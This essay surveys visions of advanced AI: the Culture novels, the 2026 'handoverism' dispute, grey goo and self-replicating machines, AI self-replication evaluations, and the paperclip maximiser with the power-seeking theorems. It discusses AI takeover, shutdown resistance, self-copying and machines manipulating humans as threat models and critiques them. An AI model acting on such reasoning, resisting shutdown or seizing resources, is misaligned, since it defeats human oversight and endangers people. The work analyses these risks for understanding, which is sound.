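Banks acknowledged the limits of the voting. A supervising machine usually carries out the decisions, while people serve mostly as liaison officers. Fewer votes are possible on a starship, where the Mind and the vessel are nearly the same thing. He wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

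The novels show more of the Culture's faults than the essay does. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) collect some of the complaints. Horza, who fights for the Idirans in *Consider Phlebas*, tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." In *Look to Windward*, a visitor called Ziller says that people who have removed every real danger find their lives so hollow that they have to recreate the dangers artificially. A Mind in the same book describes its kind as "close to gods, and on the far side". In *The Player of Games*, the machines manipulate a human game-player into entering a contest that brings down an empire.

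*Excession* goes furthest, because the Minds are its protagonists. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie, who says of the human characters that the main plot is "played out over their heads". Some of the Minds use the arrival of a mysterious object to entrap the Affront, a cruel species. Millions of people live aboard ships run by Minds like these, and a vote would be of little use to them if they did not know what their ship was planning.

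Boucher and McAvan argue that the books raise these doubts and then neutralise them. Horza and Ziller get good lines, but such characters defeat themselves, and the Culture is left as the only bearable place to live. That is a fair description of the plots, but what the plots can show is limited, because Banks chose to make the machines' critics lose.

The objection that the Culture's people are pets is easiest to assess if we separate comfort from power. Pets often live well, and the Culture's people live better than any pet. But a pet's good life depends on its owner staying kind, and the pet could do nothing if the owner changed. The Culture's referenda would protect people against a hostile Mind only if other Minds enforced the result. Banks's Minds do respect the votes, but he gives people no way to make them.

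### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, tried to remove the problem of the owner and the pet. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. His main evidence was the long exponential improvement in computing, which he expected to continue because each generation of technology helps people build the next. He was optimistic about what would follow because he expected people to merge with the machines, connected by tiny devices in the brain. Artificial intelligence would then share human values because it would be part of the people who held them.

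This at least gives machines a reason to care about people that doesn't require them to be generous, but it only works if the merger comes early enough. A company can train a very capable AI in a data centre without connecting it to anybody's brain, and by 2026 the leading companies were doing roughly that. If such a system passes human intelligence first, the merger comes too late to give it human values.

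Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. If a mind is one part human to a billion parts machine, it is unclear why the human part would decide what the whole mind wanted. Even if it did, the mind might still be dangerous, because some human values have made people dangerous to each other. Vinge's reviewer presumably had this in mind when he warned of a sinister elite.

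### Machines of Loving Grace

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known recent description of a good outcome. The title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over people and animals. Amodei tried to keep science fiction out of the essay because he thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the subject less seriously.

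He described "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without help. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tried to describe the five to ten years after its arrival.

Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world in days. Cells grow at their own speed, and some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits take time to change. He still thought that AI could speed up the great discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, at least tenfold. He reasoned that a few unusually able researchers make most of these discoveries, and that people could often have made them years earlier.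 An intelligence explosion that ran into these limits would be considerably slower than Good's argument implies, at least outside computing.

The essay contains almost no argument that the AI would care about people. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to harm people or break laws, and that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". That is legitimate in an essay about what happens if everything goes right, but it means readers cannot use the essay as evidence that everything will. Amodei is also more cautious than Banks about politics. Banks thought life in space would push any society towards a kind of anarchy, whereas Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and said people would have to fight for them.

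He sensibly answers Ziller's complaint by pointing out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. They could spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better.

Amodei found the economic problem harder. He expected AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that most people could no longer earn a living under present arrangements. He raised the possibility of an economy of AI systems that hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that the judgement should derive ultimately from human values, and that every such scheme has "tons of possible problems". Even so, this arrangement comes close to the one that critics of the Culture complain about, because people would live on an allowance and machines would decide what they had to do for it.

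Amodei is wary of science fiction, but he ended with the Culture. MetaFilter's *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024) quotes his view that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", the sum of "a million small decisions that have clear moral force". As Boucher and McAvan note, he took his example from *The Player of Games*. This is an odd choice because, in their account of the plot, the Culture wins because its machines deceive people, including the man who plays the game for it. The novel is therefore poor evidence that fairness and cooperation are a winning strategy, though they may still be one.

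Continuations' *machina deus*, a critical blog post, finds in Amodei's essay "a deep longing for a submission to gods". Part of its evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's model, most associated the words "loving grace" with Jesus Christ. That association is hardly evidence of what Amodei longs for, since he borrowed the phrase. The passage on the AI-run economy would have been better evidence, although Amodei offers such an economy as one option among several.

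### The argument over handing control to AI

In November 2026 these questions turned into a public quarrel among AI companies. On the 25th, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic held a view that people had begun to call "handoverism". *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a follow-up Axios story, describes this as the belief that AI will one day be so capable that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to it. Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so both the company and its rivals had a commercial interest in the outcome of the argument.

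Axios relied on unnamed sources and on an internal slide that had come out in litigation. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a post on a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The slide contains a question about the company's vision for a better world, followed in brackets by "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is several years old and may have been a joke or a provocation. It is evidence that somebody at Anthropic had thought of the idea, but only weak evidence that the company was pursuing it.

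NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* collects statements from others, and nobody it quotes recommends handing society over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay" with such a handover. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called the idea a "silent consensus" and very common among people who work on AI safety, but added that they "don't always think it's good".

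Ball's last remark matters because the word "handoverism" covers both a forecast and a recommendation. Elon Musk has warned for years that people will be like "pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Someone can expect people to lose control to AI and still work hard to prevent it. Counting the safety researchers who expect a handover therefore doesn't measure how many would welcome one.

The newsletter Obsolete opposes handing over control to machines, but it makes the clearest case for doing so. It imagines robots becoming so much better than human surgeons that it seems wrong to let a person operate when a robot is available. The same then happens in one field after another. If the machines also served people's considered preferences, human government might come to feel like "letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship". Obsolete accepts part of this argument, at least for areas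 where machines could more effectively get people what they all want.

Banks himself believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, because intelligence, unlike a market, can look ahead. But he thought that real planned economies had failed to give citizens the continual and decisive part in choosing the goals that he considered vital. So even the Culture's creator did not argue that good planning was enough to justify taking decisions away from people.

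Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit prints in full. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions. He said that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. It would apply even to a perfectly kind AI, so it would rule out the Culture's form of government wherever the votes are only a courtesy. He could still admire the Culture's values, and the passage at the end of his essay praises only those.

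He then separated governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. He thought automating these tasks would save many lives, but he saw reasons to limit it when people would lose their jobs too quickly or could not trust an AI's work on AI safety. The limit closest to Good's argument concerned AI systems that build their successors. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it did not expect that Claude could safely do this fully autonomously. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

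The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear at the extremes but harder to apply as the tasks grow. Suppose that AI systems draft a country's budget, forecast its effects and check that officials have carried it out. Parliament still votes, but the vote adds little if no member can follow the reasoning. Each step automated a task, and the country has ended up with something like the Culture's arrangement, in which machines carry out the decisions and people act as liaison officers. One practical test is whether people could take a task back. A hospital, for example, can stop using surgical robots only if it has kept some human surgeons in practice.

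Obsolete raises a different objection, which Amodei's reply does not answer. Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down, says democratic processes should govern AI. The newsletter responds that nobody voted on whether to build machines that can replace human labour, and doubts that any public would vote for it. It sharply distinguishes individuals choosing to delegate particular decisions from a small group of technologists making the choice permanently for everybody. Amodei could answer that no earlier technology waited for a referendum either. But he thinks this one could endanger everyone, so the comparison is more awkward for him than for an executive who sees AI as an ordinary product.

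Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, doubts the laboratories have chosen to hand over power and thinks they have no plan at all. He asks how people who had built a superintelligence would avoid handing power to it, and says that if the only way were to do something even worse, perhaps they should not build it. Amodei explains in his reply why people should keep control, and Altman and Wang agree that they should, but none of their statements explains how people could do so once machines were far more capable. Vinge thought they could not, and in the Culture people keep only as much control as the Minds allow.

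## Grey goo and other self-replicating machines

Even machines with almost no intelligence could become uncontrollable. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described such machines, smaller than a living cell, that might copy themselves until they had destroyed all life, an outcome that came to be called "grey goo". Few experts still expect it, but similar arguments about copying now appear in writing on robots, space probes, bacteria and software.

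### Drexler's arithmetic

Drexler proposed an "assembler", a molecular machine with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. It would read instructions from a tape and place molecules one by one. Given the right instructions and materials, it could build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage in which Drexler calculated how quickly it could do so.

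Eric Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms in a reasonable design for a self-replicating machine and assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But if every copy also makes copies, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same time.

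Those 69 billion machines would weigh about a milligram, assuming their atoms are as heavy as carbon on average. They would reach a tonne after 66 doublings, in just over 18 hours. After 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler took the calculation that far, but added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then.

Drexler warned specifically about replicators that could feed outdoors. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his description of tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler thought a laboratory accident might be enough to release them. He also remarked that such machines might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass", since they could win an evolutionary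 contest without being worth anything.

Doubling also requires machines that last. Freitas and Merkle point out that a real replicator would probably wear out or be damaged after making some number of copies. If each machine broke down after making one copy, it would only replace itself, and the population would not grow.

### How fast replicators could eat the living world

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, made the first systematic attempt to quantify the danger, which he renamed "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. He started with about the most dangerous machine he thought plausible, which had 70 million atoms and copied itself in 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. He assumed the machines were mostly carbon, so they could turn a little under a quarter of the world's living matter into copies and would leave the rest as sludge. If nothing slowed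 them down, the descendants of one machine would do this in about two hours.

Distance alone would prevent an accident from causing this. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from a single release site, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes from a million. Somebody would therefore have to plant them all over the world first. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* calls grey goo "a purely imaginary danger", partly because assemblers could not travel far unless something carried them and would run out of raw material. Freitas's figures make these two points less reassuring, because the wind would carry the machines, and if they can eat anything alive, they would not run out of raw material until they had consumed all life.

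Some elements might run short sooner. The designs Freitas looked at were 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might find a design that needed less.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas estimated that turning living matter into a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth sheds extra heat only by warming and radiating more. If the machines copied themselves slowly enough to warm the surface by no more than about 4°C, which he thought climate scientists would notice at once, the last doubling would take about 20 months. Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process, but by his own rule of thumb the heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, which would be more than three years.

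Machines that replicated faster would run hotter. At the boiling point of water, the last doubling could take about 12 days, but the heat would also boil the material the machines consume. Heat also causes errors. A molecular force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27°C would do so 3% of the time at 227°C, which is a serious problem for a machine that must place millions of atoms correctly.

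This reassurance depends on the machines wasting a lot of energy as heat. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without producing enough heat to boil anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that even plants, after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

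"Grey dust", airborne machines that live on sunlight and the gases in the air, would leave defenders very little time. It would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days, about when instruments would notice the dimming, and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. Freitas proposed a fleet of robots, unable to copy themselves, that would sweep the atmosphere with microscopic nets. The fleet would have to be ready in advance and built with nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. Freitas thought deliberate attacks on living things would be even harder to stop, because the machines could multiply in secret first, and defenders would lose most of their advantages once the destruction began.

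Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early warning of every version he examined. He thought an accident was highly unlikely because a machine able to digest all kinds of life would take a long, deliberate effort to design. He recommended using satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. News reports that grey goo is impossible therefore overstate his conclusions.

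### Bill Joy and giving up research

Freitas was partly responding to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that a replicator, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can turn one mistake into many. Small groups might also be able to use these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Grey goo was his clearest example of an accident too destructive to risk. He wanted people to "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, and he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

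Freitas and Merkle replied that relinquishing molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would fail to stop the research and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. Joy also distrusted the defences. He thought that a protective shield of tiny machines might itself attack living things, as an overactive immune system attacks the body.

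Joy's precedent, the renunciation of biological weapons, gives some support to both sides. Most countries gave the weapons up, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Freitas's moratorium was also a form of relinquishment, so the two sides were closer than their argument suggests. His moratorium covered one kind of machine that hardly anyone had a good reason to build, while Joy's proposal could also have stopped work on medicines and materials. A narrow ban like Freitas's is easier to justify and probably easier to enforce.

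Public alarm about grey goo grew anyway. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) depicts swarms of tiny evolving robots that infect people. University of Toronto Magazine notes that many consider the association between nanotechnology and grey goo unfair.

### Whether anyone could build an assembler

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold all the nearby atoms at once, and its fingers, which are also made of atoms, would not fit ("fat fingers"). Atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them ("sticky fingers").

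Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would press one reactive molecule against another in a chosen place, and the two would react by ordinary chemistry. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, assembles molecules to instructions without holding every atom. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that if the assembler used something like ribosomes and enzymes, it would need water and could not make materials such as steel or silicon. If it worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry it would use. Drexler said it would work more like a factory than a cell, which Smalley found far too vague.

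Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer, and nobody has settled it by building an assembler. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines by a critic of Drexler's designs, accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because cells are full of them. But cells are soft and wet and live on a limited range of foods, so although they show that molecular replicators can exist, they don't show that engineers could build a hard, dry one that can consume any material.

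### Drexler's retreat

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific reply to an "overactive fear". Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturer has no use for free-living replicators. A molecular factory could be bolted to a desk and run on purified chemicals that do not exist in nature. It could make the parts for a second factory when its owner asked, so production could still grow exponentially. But because the factory could not move, forage or evolve, it would not escape and eat a forest.

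According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler still accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. They wanted a ban on building them, but they worried more about ordinary weapons, which would be easier to make and more attractive to governments. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He complains that a newspaper reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then two sentences later as warning of powerful weapons that do not replicate.

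The retreat relies on engineers having little reason to build a free-living replicator and finding it very hard. A superintelligence might find it easier, and the damage would not deter an indifferent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas thanks for comments on his draft, has since often imagined a superintelligence that designs molecular machines and gets a laboratory to make the first ones. The machine would then have to solve the chemistry problem Smalley raised. It may still find that the chemistry does not work, or need years of experiments to find out. Phoenix and Drexler's point about manufacturing also applies to a superintelligence, which might have no more use for goo than a human manufacturer does.

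### Factories that build factories

Forecasts about machines of ordinary size now use some of the same arithmetic. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots replace human labour in mines, factories and power stations. Today, building more machines eventually stops helping because there are too few people to run them. That limit would disappear if robots could do nearly all the work, including making more robots.

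MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several estimates of how fast self-replicating industry could grow. If automated factories could duplicate themselves in two years, and their owners used three quarters of them for this, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot working nearly round the clock might replace five people earning $50,000 each and pay for itself in under six months. They cite living things as evidence of what may eventually be possible. A fruit fly population can double its total weight in less than a week, and duckweed can do so in less than two days.

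*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, suggests that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with roughly today's physical technology, and that much smaller machines might eventually do it in days or weeks. The robot economy in *AI 2027* depends on this kind of growth.

The factory estimate is easier to believe than the other two. The six-month figure measures how soon a buyer recovers the price of a robot, not how long it takes to build another one along with its chips and power supply. Falling wages would also lengthen that payback period as robots became common. Flies and duckweed grow quickly because their food is ready to eat, whereas robots would need materials such as copper that have to be mined.

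Freitas's limits also apply at this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that multiplying the world's energy use by a hundred with present solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits, though they expect engineers to use poorer ores or find substitutes. They also calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by about 25°C.

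If industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Drexler's assemblers would multiply that much in under three hours. People would have far longer to react to the factories than to grey goo, but less desire to stop them, because the factories would be making some people rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country that held back could lose power to one that did not.

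### Probes that settle galaxies

Speed matters much less for self-replicating machines in space. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could contain a complete description of itself and use it to build a copy. Later writers applied the idea to a spacecraft that lands near another star, builds copies of itself from local rock and sends them on to other stars.

If each probe makes two successors, 37 generations would be enough to send a probe to every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That is one more doubling than Drexler's machines complete in ten hours. Even if each generation spends a century building, construction adds only 3,700 years. Crossing the galaxy at 1% of the speed of light takes about ten million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

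In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used reasoning like this to argue that there are no other intelligent civilizations in the galaxy, because their probes would already be here. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that a sensible civilization would not build machines that might consume everything, including their makers. Their reply holds only if every civilization is sensible or the sensible ones police the rest. Tipler also had to assume that probes could work for millions of years without being ruined by copying errors, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

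In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg extended the idea to other galaxies. They calculated that a civilization able to capture all of the Sun's energy could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with about six hours of that output. If they are right, the first to build such probes, human or machine, could decide the fate of a vast region of space. This is why self-replication matters so much to writers who worry about what a superintelligence would want.

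### Mirror bacteria

The replicator that worries biologists most is a hypothetical living one, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, because they identify their targets largely by shape.

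In December 2024, several dozen scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* along with a long technical report. They thought mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread largely unchecked. They expected that creating one would take at least another decade. They wrote that nobody should make mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence of safety appeared. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this work and include mirror bacteria among the things that atomically precise manufacturing could one day produce.

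Scientists who met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 2025 widely opposed making a complete mirror organism, but they disagreed about how much of the research leading up to one to restrict. Mirror molecules on their own cannot reproduce, and they could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A working mirror ribosome would help people make those molecules, but it would be more worrying because it would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror cell.

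This is close to what Joy asked for in 2000, although these scientists want to give up only one organism and perhaps a few steps towards it, not a whole field. Freitas and Merkle's objections are weaker here because researchers can work on many of the defences without a live mirror bacterium, and nobody can yet make one secretly in a garage.

### AI systems that copy themselves

A computer program is far easier to copy than a robot or a bacterium. The difficult part for an AI system would be copying itself without its owner's help, because it would have to obtain computers and money and keep the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, separately tests the skills this would require. The best models passed under 5% of these tests in 2023 and over 60% in 2025.

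The institute ran the tests in simplified, controlled settings and cautioned that the models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. A real attempt would also require using the skills in sequence. If it took five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the attempt would succeed about 8% of the time. The odds might be considerably better if the system could try again, or worse if its first failure exposed it.

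The limits that scarce materials and waste heat place on grey goo have rough equivalents for AI models that copy themselves. A leading model runs on expensive, specialised chips, so its copies would compete for a limited supply, and someone would eventually notice how much electricity they used. A smaller model could hide more easily but would be less capable. The test results measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try to without instructions.

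### Which versions experts still support

The idea of accidental grey goo has very little support left, since Drexler has disowned it and Freitas, who calculated the temperature it would reach, thought it highly unlikely. Some writers on AI risk still defend a scenario in which a superintelligence builds molecular replicators on purpose, but they have to assume both the superintelligence and a chemistry that many chemists doubt.

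The warning about mirror bacteria has the strongest expert support. It comes from people who know how to do the research and had reasons to continue it, and mirror bacteria would closely resemble organisms that already replicate. The warning could still be wrong about how well they would survive outdoors, but testing that directly would require making them.

Opinion on the industrial explosion is more divided. It would need no new physics, since robots already help to build robots, but economists disagree about how soon machines could replace the remaining human labour and what would slow growth after that. For software, researchers at least have results from tests they can repeat with each new model.

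## The paperclip maximiser and the argument from indifference

Grey goo would destroy the living world by copying itself, with no further purpose. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, now the standard illustration of an indifferent superintelligence, would do similar damage in pursuit of a trivial goal that has nothing to do with people. The argument behind it does not depend on paperclips, and critics have disputed nearly every step of it.

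### The thought experiment

Later in his 2003 paper, Bostrom returned to his example of an arbitrary goal, making paperclips, and imagined well-meaning programmers giving it to a superintelligence through a big design mistake. Because making paperclips is its top goal, the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom has the machine's owners put it in charge of a factory and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. He also considers the obvious fix, asking for a limited number. A machine whose goal is exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it may go on building equipment to check. He had made the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with an agent whose goal is only 32 paperclips. The agent keeps testing them because each test adds a little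 confidence and sacrifices nothing it values.

According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, whereas they might about curing cancer. Kinder-sounding goals can go wrong in the same way. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI whose goal is to increase smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and which fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

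Yudkowsky's share in the idea is disputed. Bostrom usually gets the credit, but Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list in the same year about an AI devoted to making paperclips, and Bostrom's paper cites him on related points. Their versions also illustrate different mistakes. Yudkowsky has since said he had in mind an AI whose training goes wrong, so that its goal becomes making some tiny shape nobody asked for. Bostrom's factory owners get what they asked for, so better instructions might have saved them, but better instructions would not prevent the accident Yudkowsky describes.

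Bostrom meant to show that great ability and a harmless-sounding goal could together cause a catastrophe. He did not predict that anyone would build this machine, and he gave no probability that a real superintelligence would have such a goal. The 2003 paper ends by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help people survive other dangers.

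### Almost any goal, and much the same means

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" might be a better word. A chess program illustrates the thesis on a small scale. If its programmer reverses the sign of the score it maximises, the same search will be as good at finding losing moves as it was at finding winning ones.

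Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limited the thesis to what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that every goal is equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they chose. He separately claimed that a sand-counting AI would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That claim looks weaker now that companies train AI on enormous amounts of human writing.

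The next step is instrumental convergence. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that unless its designers took care to prevent this, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive". People file tax returns to avoid trouble with the authorities, which would interfere with most of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

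Bostrom lists five widely useful means: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Most have exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust its promises. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it requires. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

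Bostrom thought a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have very strong reasons to acquire resources. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use matter from other stars to build defences around that planet and computers to plan how best to run it. Self-replicating probes would let it do this with few initial resources. But if there were rivals of similar power, someone else might already hold the resources, or expansion might use more resources than it gained. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how such rivalry would change the argument.

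The machine could then harm people without any ill will, as in Soares's argument about energy and rivals. People might also try to switch it off. If its goal gives no weight to their welfare and it can safely remove them, it has some reason to do so and no reason of its own not to. Lem's Golem avoids this conclusion by leaving, but a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to stay, because it could make paperclips from the matter it would otherwise leave behind.

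The argument also means that good behaviour is weak evidence about goals. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as this gets it more digits. If its situation changed so that it expected more digits without people, it would stop cooperating, even though its goal would be the same.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For years these claims rested on examples. One was a story by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Sceptics replied that people were imagining machines with human ambitions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically.

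They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each state gives some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked which moves would be optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards, rather than what one particular agent would do.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a dead end A, or right, to a junction that leads to dead ends B and C. Its reward depends only on where it finishes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three dead ends. The highest reward is at B or C in four of them and at A in two, so going right is usually best. If A stands for being switched off, the agent will avoid it under most of these assignments, without needing a separate goal of survival.

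The general theorem covers environments where one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the other choice's options, plus others. Shuffling which state receives which reward turns any reward function into a family of reward functions, and for at least half of them, keeping the larger set of options is optimal. When the options are states the agent can stay in forever, the theorem applies to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

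Turner and colleagues also gave a definition of power. Roughly, the power of a state is the reward an agent could collect from there if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. The reward for the starting state does not count, since the agent had no control over it. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best total the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward at s itself, E is the average over reward functions, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. With nine such places it would be 9/10.

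A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the lower bound from "at least half" to at least three quarters in one small example. The tendency is stronger when the larger set of options contains more copies of the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves a great many outcomes open, dying at once would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

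These results answer the charge of anthropomorphism well, because the tendency comes from the layout of the environment and the proof does not refer to ambition or fear. But "most reward functions" means most of those produced by shuffling, which is not how AI companies choose rewards. If a company rewarded only being switched off, an optimal agent would get itself switched off. By the formal definition, the switched-off state would then have as much power as any state can.

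The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, whereas training produces policies that are good, but not necessarily optimal, at what the developers rewarded. Turner and colleagues hoped later work would extend the theory to trained systems. Turner has since expressed regret about the paper, because readers took a result about optimal policies as a prediction about trained ones. Power in this model can also mean just keeping a few options open. The theorem doesn't include people, so anyone who concludes that an AI would overthrow them has to show separately that doing so would give it more options than cooperating.

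### When a paperclip maker would seize the world

A small calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose an agent can either leave people alone and make a billion (10⁹) paperclips for certain, or try to seize the world's resources, with a 0.1 probability of making 10¹⁵ paperclips and otherwise making none.

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will try to seize them, because it expects to get 10¹⁴ clips by trying, a hundred thousand times as many as if it did not try. It would try at any chance of success above one in a million.

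Now suppose the agent values n paperclips at n/(n + 10⁹). The first billion clips are worth 0.5, and because the value never reaches 1, all the other clips in the universe would add less than 0.5. Leaving people alone is worth 0.5 to the agent and taking over is worth about 0.1, so it leaves them alone. But it is just as indifferent to them as before, and small changes to the situation would make taking over the better option again.

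| Case | Value of leaving people alone | Value of seizing resources | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip counts equally | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | Seize |
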